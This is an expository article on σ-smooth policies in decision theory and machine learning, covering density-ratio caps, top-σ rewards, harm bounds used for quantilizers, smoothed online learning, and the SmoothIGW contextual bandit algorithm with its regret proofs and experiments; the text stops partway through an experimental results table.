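# Smooth policies: limiting how much probability a decision-maker may put on any one action

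## What a smooth policy is and what the bound guarantees

A smooth policy is a rule for choosing among actions that limits how much more likely any action can be than it is under a reference distribution. For a number σ (sigma) between 0 and 1, a policy is σ-smooth if it gives no action more than 1/σ times its reference probability. At σ = 0.1, for example, an action with a reference probability of 1% can have a probability of at most 10%. The idea belongs to mathematical decision theory and machine learning theory. Learning theorists compare learners against smooth policies when there are too many actions to try them all. Some writers on AI safety propose that an agent follow a smooth policy in case its reward is wrong. In game theory, the same bound defines smooth Nash equilibrium, a weaker form of Nash equilibrium that is sometimes much easier to compute.

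### Policies, rewards and the base distribution

In each situation, a decision-maker picks one action from a set. Each action has a reward, which most papers scale to lie between 0 and 1. Several papers use losses instead, so the best action has the lowest loss, but the mathematics is the same. A policy gives a probability distribution over the actions for each situation. The maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest reward, is the special case that puts all its probability on one action.

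Much of the theory concerns the bandit problem. Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, study a standard version. In each round, the learner sees the situation, picks an action, and then sees the loss of that action only. Suppose there are a million actions and only one is good. If nothing links one action's loss to another's, the learner has to try nearly all of them to find it, which Zhu and Mineiro liken to looking for a needle in a haystack. A policy that has to spread its probability can't put it all on the good action either. They therefore compare the learner with the best policy of that kind, and call the learner's shortfall the smooth regret.

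A policy's spread is measured relative to a base distribution, written μ, which is a distribution over actions fixed beforehand. In the simplest case μ is uniform, but it can also be the frequencies with which people choose each action. The density ratio is the probability that the policy gives an action divided by the probability that μ gives it, and smoothness is a limit on that ratio.

### The definition

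Take n actions and a uniform base, which gives each of them 1/n. A policy is then σ-smooth when no action gets more than 1/(σn). Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, write the set of these policies as all probability vectors x with

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1/(σn) for every action i,

and call it the smooth distribution polytope (a polytope is a solid with flat faces). The smoothness parameter σ runs from 1/n to 1. At σ = 1/n the cap equals 1 and rules nothing out. At σ = 1 the cap is 1/n, and n probabilities that may not exceed 1/n add up to 1 only if every one of them equals 1/n, so the base distribution is the only policy left. Larger σ means a tighter cap. Information theorists would put the same condition in terms of min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of a distribution's largest probability: under a uniform base, a policy is σ-smooth exactly when its min-entropy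 is at least log(σn).

Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give the definition for any base. A distribution p is σ-smooth with respect to μ if p puts no probability where μ puts none, and if the density ratio dp/dμ is at most 1/σ, leaving aside sets of probability zero. For finitely many actions this comes down to

p(a) ≤ μ(a)/σ for every action a.

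The cap now differs from action to action. At σ = 0.1, an action with base probability 0.001 can get a probability of at most 0.01. An action with base probability 0.3 has a nominal cap of 3, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. An action that the base never takes must have probability zero, however small σ is.

It is often easier to use an equivalent condition on sets of actions: p(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set A. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) state this form, with a uniform base, in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*. Adding up the caps on the single actions in A gives the inequality, and applying it to sets with one member gives back the caps. The inequality also shows how far a smooth policy has to spread. If A is the set of actions the policy ever takes, then p(A) = 1, so μ(A) must be at least σ. With n actions that are equally likely under μ, the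 policy must use at least σn of them. If the action is a price between 0 and 1 and the base is uniform, the policy must use a set of prices with total width at least σ, and no single price can have positive probability.

Suppose there are 100 actions with rewards 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00, and the base distribution is uniform. At σ = 0.1, the cap on each action's probability is 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1. The maximiser gets a reward of 1.00 by putting probability 1 on the best action, which is ten times the cap. The base distribution puts only 0.01 on each action, so it is within the cap, and its expected reward is 0.505, the average of all the rewards.

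### The most a smooth policy can earn

The best σ-smooth policy earns the average reward of the best σ share of actions, the top-σ average. Suppose k = σn is a whole number, so that the cap on each action is 1/k. If a policy gives any of the k best actions less than 1/k, their probabilities total less than 1, so some probability must lie on worse actions. Moving probability from a worse action to the one below its cap cannot lower the expected reward. Repeating this until each of the k best actions has exactly 1/k produces a uniform choice among them.

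The same result also follows from a lemma by Haghtalab and her co-authors, which shows that every σ-smooth distribution on n points is a mixture of uniform distributions over sets of at least σn points. The reward of a smooth policy is therefore a weighted average of the average rewards of such sets, and no set that large has a higher average than the top k.

When the base is not uniform, or σn is not a whole number, the best policy assigns probability in the same way. It gives the best action its cap of μ(a)/σ, then gives the next best action its own cap, and so on until the last action gets whatever probability remains. Financial analysts apply the same top-σ average to a portfolio's worst losses and call it expected shortfall.

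In the example, the ten best actions have rewards from 0.91 to 1.00, with an average of 0.955. The cap therefore reduces the best achievable reward by 0.045. This loss is small because the rewards are evenly spread and the tenth-best action is nearly as good as the best. If one action instead has a reward of 1 and the other 99 have a reward of 0, the best smooth policy earns only 0.1. If ten actions tie for the top reward, there is no loss. The loss thus depends on how rare good actions are under the base distribution, and the number of actions matters only through its effect on that rarity.

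Daskalakis and colleagues estimate the top-σ average by sampling N actions uniformly, finding the value of each and averaging the best σN of them. The N needed for a given accuracy does not grow with n.

### The most harm a smooth policy can do

Suppose each action a also carries a cost c(a) that is never negative. The expected cost of a σ-smooth policy p is

Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (μ(a)/σ)·c(a) = (1/σ) × the expected cost under μ.

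The proof takes one line, replacing each p(a) with its cap. It doesn't use the reward or require anyone to know c, so the inequality also covers hidden harm, which is a cost that the reward leaves out. Safety arguments for the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top share of the base distribution, start from this inequality.

Suppose one of the 100 actions does damage of 1 and the rest do none. The base distribution picks the damaging action one time in a hundred, so its expected harm is 0.01. Any 0.1-smooth policy has an expected harm of at most 0.1, whichever action is the damaging one. If the damaging action has the highest reward, a maximiser does damage of 1 every time. The best 0.1-smooth policy reaches its limit of 0.1 in that case, so the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about which action is harmful.

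Two conditions matter in practice. First, no action's harm can be negative. If hidden benefits counted as negative harm, they could cancel the real harms and give the base distribution a low average, while a policy could still choose only the harmful actions. Second, the base distribution must be fairly safe. If ten of the 100 actions do damage, the expected harm under the base is 0.1 and the bound for a 0.1-smooth policy is 1. That bound excludes nothing, since the ten harmful actions may be the ten best.

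### How many draws from the base reproduce a smooth policy

A modest number of draws from μ will, with high probability, contain a draw from any given σ-smooth policy p. This follows from rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) sets out the method in terms of the largest density ratio. The method draws actions one at a time from μ and keeps a drawn action a with probability σ·p(a)/μ(a), which is at most 1 because p is σ-smooth. The chance of drawing a and keeping it is μ(a) × σ·p(a)/μ(a) = σ·p(a). These chances add up to σ over all actions, so each draw is kept with probability σ, and the kept actions follow p exactly.

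The probability that all k draws fail is (1 − σ)^k, which is at most e^(−σk). This upper bound falls to δ when k reaches ln(1/δ)/σ. For σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives 47 draws, and the exact expression (1 − σ)^k gives 44.

The calculation doesn't use the number of actions, so 44 draws are enough for a hundred actions or a hundred million. The same method would take about 4.6 million draws for a maximiser over a million actions, because that policy is smooth only at σ = 1/1,000,000. The guarantee applies to one policy at a time, so a single batch of 44 draws is not guaranteed to work for every smooth policy at once with probability 0.99. Whoever selects the surviving draw must also be able to compute the density ratio.

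For the 100 actions, the three quantities change with σ as follows.

| σ | Cap on each action | Reward of the best smooth policy | Largest factor by which harm can exceed the base's | Draws needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.755 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.955 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.980 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 100 | 459 |

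Loosening the cap from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 raises the reward by 0.45 and multiplies the harm factor by ten. Loosening it further to σ = 0.01 raises the reward by another 0.045 and multiplies the harm factor by ten again.

### From training examples to adversaries

Computer scientists first used smooth distributions to weight data, and only later to choose actions. Boosting turns a weak learner, whose predictions barely beat guessing, into an accurate one. The booster trains the weak learner repeatedly, each time with more weight on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong, and combines the results by a vote. AdaBoost, the best-known booster, can put a great deal of weight on a few examples, which is a problem if their labels are wrong. Rocco Servedio's SmoothBoost, from the early 2000s, keeps every weight to at most a fixed multiple of the uniform weight. *QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues,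 2025) states this condition as a cap of 1/ε times the uniform probability, which is the smooth distribution polytope with ε in place of σ.

A smooth booster only needs its weak learner to succeed on smooth distributions, but learning under this weaker requirement can take more examples. In *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) constructed a class of functions for which accurate learning takes roughly 1/γ² times as many examples as weak learning, where γ is the weak learner's edge over guessing. A factor of about 1/γ is enough when the weak learner succeeds on every distribution.

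The same distributions appear in complexity theory. Suppose every circuit of a certain size gets a particular yes-or-no function wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits might fail on different inputs, but Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is one fixed set of inputs, called a hard-core set, on which every somewhat smaller circuit does hardly better than random guessing. This set contains a constant share of all inputs. That is a smoothness condition, because the uniform distribution over a set with a share σ of all inputs has a density ratio of exactly 1/σ on that set. Adam Klivans and Servedio saw that Impagliazzo's construction amounts to boosting, with the circuits as weak learners, and *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) lists boosting among three broad approaches to proving the result.

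The letter σ and the word "smooth" in this sense come from smoothed analysis. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming runs fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some inputs. In their model, an adversary picks the worst input, and a little random noise then disturbs it. In the later formulation that Haghtalab and colleagues use, the adversary picks a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density, and the input is drawn from that distribution.

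In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, the learner predicts a label for each, and an adversary may choose each new input based on the learner's past predictions. Regret is the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best fixed predictor in some class. Even very simple tasks become impossible against such an adversary. Suppose all points between 0 and an unknown threshold have one label, and all points from the threshold to 1 have the other. The adversary can place each new point in the middle of the interval where the threshold could still be, declare the learner's prediction wrong, and repeat this forever. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) uses thresholds as the standard example of this difficulty.

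A σ-smooth adversary cannot keep this up, because with a uniform base, its chance of hitting a stretch of width w is at most w/σ, by the set form of the definition. The trick therefore rarely works once the stretch is much narrower than σ. Alexander Rakhlin and two co-authors showed in 2011 that thresholds become learnable under such a restriction. Haghtalab and her co-authors extended this to every class of yes-or-no predictors with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. They bounded the regret over T rounds by roughly √(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) and proved a lower bound close to it. Their proof applies the sampling argument in each round, replacing the adversary's choice with k uniform draws that contain it. The probability that this fails in any of the T rounds is at most T(1 − σ)^k.

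The cap in this literature restricts nature, not the learner. According to Block and colleagues, the inputs are independent draws from μ when σ = 1, and nature becomes fully adversarial as σ tends to zero. The inequalities are the same as for a smooth policy, but here a small σ makes the learner's task harder, whereas in a smooth policy it lets the decision-maker put more probability on one action.

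Recent work, including *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026), still assumes that a base distribution μ exists but not that the learner knows it. In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm that requires neither μ nor σ as input and has regret of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. This dependence on σ is much worse than the logarithmic dependence that Haghtalab's group obtained with a uniform base, but it is the best possible for a learner that does not know the base.

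### Other letters and other meanings

Notation for the cap varies between papers. Zhu and Mineiro write h for σ. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) also uses h, for a bandwidth that controls how widely a policy spreads probability around each action it picks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses h too, while *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) defines the same policies by a density ratio of at most τ. The essay *when to use quantilization* uses q for the share of the base distribution from which a quantilizer draws.

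The cap is also called density. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) states Impagliazzo's result for an arbitrary base D, in terms of a distribution that is 2δ-dense in D. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), on releasing data privately, and *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) state the cap as a plain number and leave the base implicit.

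| Source | Term | In terms of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | σ-smooth | σ |
| Zhu and Mineiro | h-smoothed kernel | h = σ |
| *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* | τ-smoothed kernel | τ = 1/σ |
| *when to use quantilization* | q-quantilizer | q = σ |
| Abbas and colleagues | ε-smooth | ε = σ |
| Blanc and colleagues | κ-smooth, or density c | κ = 1/σ, c = σ |
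| *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* | 2δ-dense in D | 2δ = σ |
| *Fast-MWEM* | 1/s-dense | s = σn |
| *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* | capped simplex of size k | k = σn |
| Block and Polyanskiy | density ratio at most M | M = 1/σ |

Neighbouring fields use the word "smooth" for unrelated things. Control engineers call a policy smooth when a small change in the state changes its action only slightly. Such a policy may be deterministic, and a deterministic policy with a continuous range of actions and a uniform base is not σ-smooth for any σ. In *Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2019), the expected reward is a smooth function of the situation. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses σ for the width of the Gaussian noise it adds to actions, and assumes that rewards are Lipschitz,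 meaning that the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in action. In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026), "smooth" describes an objective whose gradient does not change abruptly.

Spreading an action over its neighbours comes closer to the cap. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) spreads each state and action evenly over a small ball of radius σ, which always gives a bounded density. A policy of this form also satisfies the cap, although the bound depends on the ball's volume and not directly on its radius. A smooth policy need not have this form, since it may divide its probability among actions that are far apart. Gaussian noise is less reliable, because, as Block and Polyanskiy point out, when the base distribution is a fixed Gaussian, noise around an arbitrary point need not have a finite density ratio.

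The most likely confusion is between a cap on each action's probability and a floor under it. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) "smooths" a policy by mixing it with a share ζ of the uniform distribution, so that every action has at least some probability. With ζ = 0.1, the maximiser in the 100-action example still takes the best action with probability 0.901, about nine times the cap of 0.1 that applies at σ = 0.1, and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.001. The best 0.1-smooth policy instead puts probability 0.1 on each of ten actions and none on the other ninety. Game theorists know the floor from Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium of 1975, in which every player makes every move with some small probability. Daskalakis and his co-authors carefully distinguish it from their own concept.

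## The case for smooth policies as the standard a learner is judged by

In bandit theory, regret usually measures how far a learner falls short of the policy that always takes the best action. Theorists who favour smooth policies consider this standard unfair when there are very many actions, and judge the learner by its smooth regret instead.

### One good action in a million

Suppose a needle-in-a-haystack problem has a million actions, one with a loss of 0 and the rest with a loss of 1. A learner that tries a new action in each of 1,000 rounds has a 0.1% chance of finding the best one. If it fails, its regret against that action is 1,000, the largest possible.

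The best 0.001-smooth policy under a uniform base can put a probability of at most 0.001 on each action, so it loses 0.999 per round on average, or 999 over the 1,000 rounds. The learner can lose at most 1,000, so its smooth regret, measured against this policy, is at most 1.

If 1,000 of the million actions are good, the best 0.001-smooth policy divides its probability among them and loses nothing. A learner that tries actions at random finds a good one in about 1,000 rounds on average, and within 4,603 rounds with probability 99%. The smooth standard is therefore strict only when good actions are common enough to find.

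Most real losses are noisy, so a learner has to try each action several times. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, Zhu and Mineiro cite a 2012 result that any learner's worst-case regret over T rounds with n actions is at least of order √(n·T·log|F|), where F is the set of functions the learner uses to predict losses. Ignoring the logarithm, this is smaller than T only once T exceeds n. The slides mention Spotify's 82 million songs. For a recommender choosing among that many songs, a bound of this form would guarantee nothing for the first 82 million rounds. If the action were a price on a continuous scale, the bound would never guarantee anything.

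Traditionally, researchers get regret guarantees by assuming that rewards have some structure. If rewards are Lipschitz in the action, for instance, regret of order T^(2/3) is possible. But such assumptions can fail. In *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, Akshay Krishnamurthy and three co-authors give the example of a seller setting prices, whose revenue rises with the price up to the most the buyer will pay and drops to zero just above it. They also construct an extreme case with actions between 0 and 1, where the expected loss is 0.25 + 1.5·|a − 0.5| everywhere except at one unknown point, where it is 0.1. No learner can find that point in finitely many rounds. A policy that spreads its probability over a narrow interval gains nothing from the point, and the best such interval is centred on 0.5, which a learner can find. Comparing the learner with such policies therefore gives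 a meaningful guarantee without any assumption about the shape of the losses.

One objection to smooth regret is that an easier standard makes a learner look better without improving it. The learner in the one-in-a-million example has almost no smooth regret but still loses nearly every round. Zhu and Mineiro respond on their last slide that smooth regret is "NOT a compromise", because it leads to efficient algorithms and also recovers the best possible guarantees against the ordinary standard in several well-studied problems. The theorems support this response for problems where good actions are common or have good neighbours. They don't help when the only good action is rare and has no good neighbours, but no method helps in that case without extra information.

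### From quantiles to smooth regret

The earliest of these easier standards is a quantile of the rewards. *PAC Identification of a Bandit Arm Relative to a Reward Quantile*, by Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan, sets the task of finding one of the best m actions out of n, and the number of tries depends on n/m instead of n. One intended application was drug discovery, where the actions are molecular configurations and may number in the thousands. Their *Quantile-Regret Minimisation in Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2018) then turned the quantile into a standard for regret. Over T rounds, quantile regret is T times the reward at the cutoff for the top fraction ρ of actions, minus the learner's total expected reward. The paper's algorithm draws actions at random until it has some from the top fraction. It needs neither the value of ρ nor any information about how the rewards are distributed, and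 its average quantile regret per round tends to zero.

The early rates were slow. *Regret Minimisation in Multi-Armed Bandits Using Bounded Arm Memory* (Roy Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan, 2019) gives an algorithm that stores statistics for only a fixed number of actions at a time and has quantile regret of roughly T^0.81. Over a million rounds, T^0.81 is about 72,000, while √T is 1,000.

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors chose a different standard, which also covers problems where the best action depends on the situation. They start from a set Π of ordinary policies, each of which picks one action between 0 and 1 in each situation. They smooth each policy by replacing its action a with a uniform draw from the interval between a − h and a + h. Near 0 or 1, the part of this interval inside the allowed range can be as little as h wide, so the density ratio is at most 1/h and every smoothed policy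 is σ-smooth with σ = h. The learner competes with the best smoothed policy in the set, and the best achievable regret is of order √(T·log|Π|/σ). The corresponding bound for n separate actions has n in place of 1/σ, which is why this literature calls 1/σ the effective number of actions.

The worst-case bound can be pessimistic. If the expected loss is the distance from some best action, nearly optimal policies all choose actions in a narrow region, and an algorithm that discards bad policies as it goes can stop exploring elsewhere. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the regret then falls to about √T + 1/σ, up to logarithmic factors. At σ = 0.001 and a million rounds, that is about 2,000, compared with about 32,000 in the worst case.

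Their algorithms have to keep track of every policy in Π separately, which is impractical for large sets. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Majzoubi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the idea practical with an algorithm called CATS. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K possible actions and places them at the leaves of a binary tree. At each branching point, a classifier sends the situation left or right until it reaches a leaf. CATS usually plays a random action from the interval around that leaf, and with a small probability ε it plays a uniformly random action from the whole range. It trains the classifiers from the bottom of the tree up. Each round takes time proportional to log K, whereas a method that scores every action separately takes time proportional to K.

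This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The regret bound for CATS against trees of any depth is of order (T⁴·ln|F|/σ³)^(1/5), where F here is the set of classifiers. For σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 250,000, compared with about 3,200 for √(T/σ).

Smooth regret, which Zhu and Mineiro proposed in 2022, does not use a fixed way of smoothing, so the learner is also compared with σ-smooth policies that divide their probability among distant actions. Its benchmark, the top-σ average, is at least as demanding as the other two.

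The best σ-smooth policy earns at least the quantile reward, which is the reward of the action at the edge of the best share σ. Let S be the set of actions that earn at least this much. The base gives S a probability of at least σ, so restricting the base to S and rescaling multiplies its probabilities by at most 1/σ. The result is a σ-smooth policy that earns at least the quantile reward, so the best σ-smooth policy does too. The best σ-smooth policy also does at least as well as any fixed smoothed policy with a density ratio of at most 1/σ, because each of those is itself σ-smooth.

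A few cases show how large the differences can be. Each has 100 actions arranged in a line, a uniform base and σ = 0.1. The interval column gives the highest average reward over any ten neighbouring actions.

| Rewards | Quantile | Best interval | Best smooth policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00 in order | 0.91 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Five neighbouring actions have 1, the rest 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
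| Every tenth action has 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The quantile does not reflect good actions that make up less than a tenth of the total, and the interval cannot cover good actions that are far apart. Any upper bound on smooth regret is also an upper bound on regret against the quantile or the interval at the same σ.

The theorems are harder to rank because they rest on different assumptions. Zhu and Mineiro assume realisability, meaning that the true expected loss is one of the functions in the learner's set F. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) notes that the work on CATS also relies on a realisability assumption. The bounds from Krishnamurthy's group do not require realisability, and some hold even when an adversary chooses the losses. A designer who distrusts the available prediction models therefore has a reason to keep the weaker standard.

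### How SmoothIGW chooses an action

Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm, SmoothIGW, is named after inverse gap weighting, a method that gives an action less probability the worse it looks compared with the apparent best. It needs a regression method that predicts the loss of any action in any situation, and a way to draw actions from the base distribution μ.

1. The learner sees the situation and gets the current loss estimates f̂ from the regression method.
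2. It finds the greedy action â, which has the lowest estimated loss.
3. It draws one candidate action a from μ and computes the gap f̂(a) − f̂(â).
4. It plays the candidate with probability 1/(1 + σγ·gap), and otherwise plays â.
5. It observes the loss of the action it played and passes this to the regression method.

The number γ controls how sharply the learner cuts back on actions that look bad. If σγ = 90, the learner plays a candidate with a gap of 0.01 about half the time, one with a gap of 0.1 one time in ten, and one with a gap of 0.5 about one time in fifty.

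The formula comes from SquareCB, an earlier algorithm by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin for n separate actions. SquareCB gives each non-greedy action probability 1/(n + γ·gap). Dividing by the uniform probability 1/n turns this into a density ratio of n/(n + γ·gap). Zhu and Mineiro replaced n with 1/σ, the effective number of actions. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by σ then gives the weight in step 4.

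Sampling takes little computation because SmoothIGW draws only one candidate action, whereas ordinary rejection sampling from a σ-smooth policy takes about 1/σ draws on average. If SmoothIGW rejects its candidate, it takes the greedy action, so it can put far more than the capped probability on that action. SmoothIGW need not be smooth itself, because the cap applies only to the policies it is compared with.

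### Why the number of actions drops out

Zhu and Mineiro proved that with a suitable γ, the smooth regret of SmoothIGW over T rounds is at most

√(4T·Reg_Sq(T)/σ).

Reg_Sq(T) is the regression method's regret, which is its total squared prediction error minus that of the best function in F. For a finite set F, good methods keep this regret on the order of log|F|. If Reg_Sq(T) is 10 and σ is 0.01, the bound for a million rounds is about 63,000, or 0.063 per round, regardless of the number of actions.

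The proof relies on the fact that a learner who follows its estimates can only do badly if the estimates are wrong. Let P be the distribution from which the learner picks its action, Q any σ-smooth policy, and f the true expected loss. The proof looks at the quantity

(expected loss under P) − (expected loss under Q) − (γ/4) × (expected squared error of f̂ under P).

This is one round's regret minus a term that grows with the prediction errors on the actions the learner takes. The decision-estimation coefficient is the largest value this quantity can have over all f, f̂ and Q when the learner responds to f̂ with the best P. Summed over all rounds, regret is at most T times this coefficient plus (γ/4)·Reg_Sq(T). The regression method controls the second term, so the task is to find a P that keeps the coefficient small.

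For SmoothIGW, the coefficient is at most 2/(σγ). Zhu and Mineiro first remove the unknown f. An error in the estimates can raise the learner's regret in proportion to its size, while the charge grows with its square, so there is a worst error and its effect is finite. Write g(a) for the estimated gap, m(a) = 1/(1 + σγ·g(a)) for the weight in step 4, and q(a) for the density ratio of Q. Apart from a negative term, which only helps, what remains is

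E_μ[m(a)·g(a)] + (1/γ)·E_Q[q(a)/m(a) − γ·g(a)],

where E_μ and E_Q are averages over actions drawn from μ and from Q. The first average is the estimated cost of trying actions other than the greedy one. Since m·g = g/(1 + σγ·g), it is always below 1/(σγ). The second average measures the risk that Q favours actions that the learner seldom tries. Because Q is σ-smooth, q(a) is at most 1/σ, so q(a)/m(a) is at most (1 + σγ·g(a))/σ = 1/σ + γ·g(a). Subtracting γ·g(a) leaves at most 1/σ, and the factor 1/γ turns this into another 1/(σγ).

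The proof uses the cap only in this last step. If the learner were judged against the single best of n actions, q could be as large as n, and the bound would again depend on the number of actions.

The total regret is therefore at most 2T/(σγ) + (γ/4)·Reg_Sq(T), plus a small constant. A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at γ = √(8T/(σ·Reg_Sq(T))), where it equals √(2T·Reg_Sq(T)/σ). Adding the constant keeps the total within the stated bound.

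No algorithm can improve the dependence on T and σ by more than logarithmic factors. With n actions, a uniform base and σ = 1/n, the cap allows every policy, so smooth regret equals ordinary regret. The known lower bound of order √(nT) for ordinary regret is therefore also a lower bound of order √(T/σ) for smooth regret. According to Zhu and Mineiro, SmoothIGW was the first computationally efficient general-purpose algorithm with a √T guarantee of this kind.

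### When the right smoothness is unknown

SmoothIGW needs σ to be set before it starts. The learner's total loss is the loss of the best σ-smooth policy plus the smooth regret. A smaller σ lowers the policy's loss, because the policy can concentrate more on good actions, but it raises the bound on the regret. The best balance depends on how rare good actions are, which the learner usually doesn't know. Ideally, one algorithm would achieve regret of order √(T/σ) for every σ at once.

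Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that this is impossible, even when the situation never changes. Their argument uses two environments. In the first, losses are low on an interval that covers a quarter of the actions. The second has the same losses on that interval but even lower losses on a much narrower one elsewhere. A learner with low regret at σ = 1/4 can't spend many rounds outside the wide interval, because losses there are higher in the first environment. It is therefore likely to miss the narrow interval in the second environment, and its regret there at a small σ is large.

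An algorithm can achieve regret of order T^(1/(1+β))·σ^(−β) for all σ at once, where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1 in advance. No single β is best for every σ, as the figures for a million rounds show (ignoring constants and logarithms).

| σ | σ known: √(T/σ) | σ unknown, β = 1: √T/σ | σ unknown, β = 1/2: T^(2/3)/√σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
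| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 320,000 |

At σ = 0.001, the bound with β = 1 equals the number of rounds and guarantees nothing, so not knowing σ weakens the guarantee substantially. More generally, according to Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, the penalty for adapting to a problem's unknown complexity is only a logarithmic factor in supervised learning, but a polynomial one when a learner tries to minimise regret from partial feedback.

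Zhu and Mineiro reach the same trade-off curve with CORRAL, a master algorithm that Alekh Agarwal and three co-authors published in 2017. CORRAL runs several learners and gradually shifts its choices towards those with lower losses. Here the learners are modified copies of SmoothIGW with σ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 20 of them for a million rounds, so one copy's σ is always within a factor of two of the best value. In each round CORRAL picks one copy at random, lets it choose the action, and divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that copy. This division makes the loss estimates for rarely picked copies very noisy. Zhu and Mineiro therefore adjusted SmoothIGW so that its regret grows only with the square root of 1/p, where p is the lowest probability with which CORRAL has picked the copy.

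With a learning rate η, the combined algorithm has smooth regret of order 1/η + η·T·Reg_Sq(T)/σ for every σ simultaneously. Setting η = 1/√T gives the √T/σ rate in the table, ignoring the regression factor Reg_Sq(T).

### Recovering ordinary regret

In some problems the best smooth policy is as good as the best action, or nearly so, and a bound on smooth regret then also bounds ordinary regret. Suppose K* of K actions tie for the lowest loss in every situation. With a uniform base and σ = K*/K, the best smooth policy divides its probability among the tied actions and matches the best action. SmoothIGW then has ordinary regret of order √(T·K/K*), up to logarithms. Zhu and Robert Nowak showed in 2020 that this rate is the best possible when the situation never changes. The SmoothIGW result extends the rate to problems where the best actions vary with the situation.

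A learner that doesn't know K* has to fix a trade-off beforehand. If K/K* = T^α, the regret is about T^((1+α)/2) when α is known. When α is unknown, the CORRAL version achieves the larger of T^b and T^(1+α−b), for a b chosen in advance. Choosing b = 0.75 is ideal if α turns out to be 0.5. If α is 0.2, the learner gets T^0.75 where T^0.6 was possible, and if α is 0.8, the exponent exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

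When rewards are Lipschitz on the range from 0 to 1, there may be only one best action, but its neighbours are nearly as good. If the range is cut into intervals of width σ, the policy that picks uniformly from the interval containing the best action is σ-smooth. Its loss exceeds the best action's by at most Lσ per round, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so the ordinary regret over T rounds is at most the smooth regret plus LσT. With L = 1 and a million rounds, choosing σ = 0.01 makes √(T/σ) and σT both equal to 10,000. In general, the two terms balance at σ = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3), the best possible rate for Lipschitz rewards.

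The same reasoning applies to Hölder continuity, a weaker condition in which the loss changes by at most L times the distance raised to a power α. The extra term becomes L·σ^α·T, and the optimal regret is of order T^((α+1)/(2α+1)), which is T^(3/4) at α = 1/2. When L and α are unknown, the CORRAL version matches the best trade-off that Hédi Hadiji established in 2019, up to logarithmic factors. This approach can fail badly when rewards are linear in an action's features, for reasons connected with the base distribution.

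### The experiments of 2022

Zhu and Mineiro tested their algorithms on two kinds of problem. The first used 10,025 captions from the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, with readers' average ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each caption was one action, and the learner did not see its text. The loss for choosing a caption was randomly 0 or 1, with an average of one minus the caption's rating. The experiment ran for 100,000 rounds, enough to try each caption only about ten times. Because 54 captions shared the lowest possible average loss, smooth regret equals ordinary regret at σ = 54/10,025, which makes the effective number of actions about 186.

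They ran CORRAL over eight copies of SmoothIGW with their first choice of settings, and compared it with empMOSS++, the strongest method in Zhu and Nowak's earlier study of problems with many best actions. The results were statistically indistinguishable. SmoothIGW can also handle problems with changing situations, and this generality did not measurably hurt its performance against the more specialised method.

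The second test compared SmoothIGW with CATS on five datasets that Majzoubi and her co-authors had taken from OpenML, a public repository, and converted into bandit problems. The learner sees the features of an example and picks a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance to the true value. SmoothIGW ran with a linear model and with a more flexible nonlinear one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average loss, multiplied by 1,000.

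| Dataset | CATS | SmoothIGW, linear | SmoothIGW, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cpu | 55–57 | 40.6–40.7 | 38.6–38.7 |
| Fri | 183–187 | 161–163 | 156–157 |
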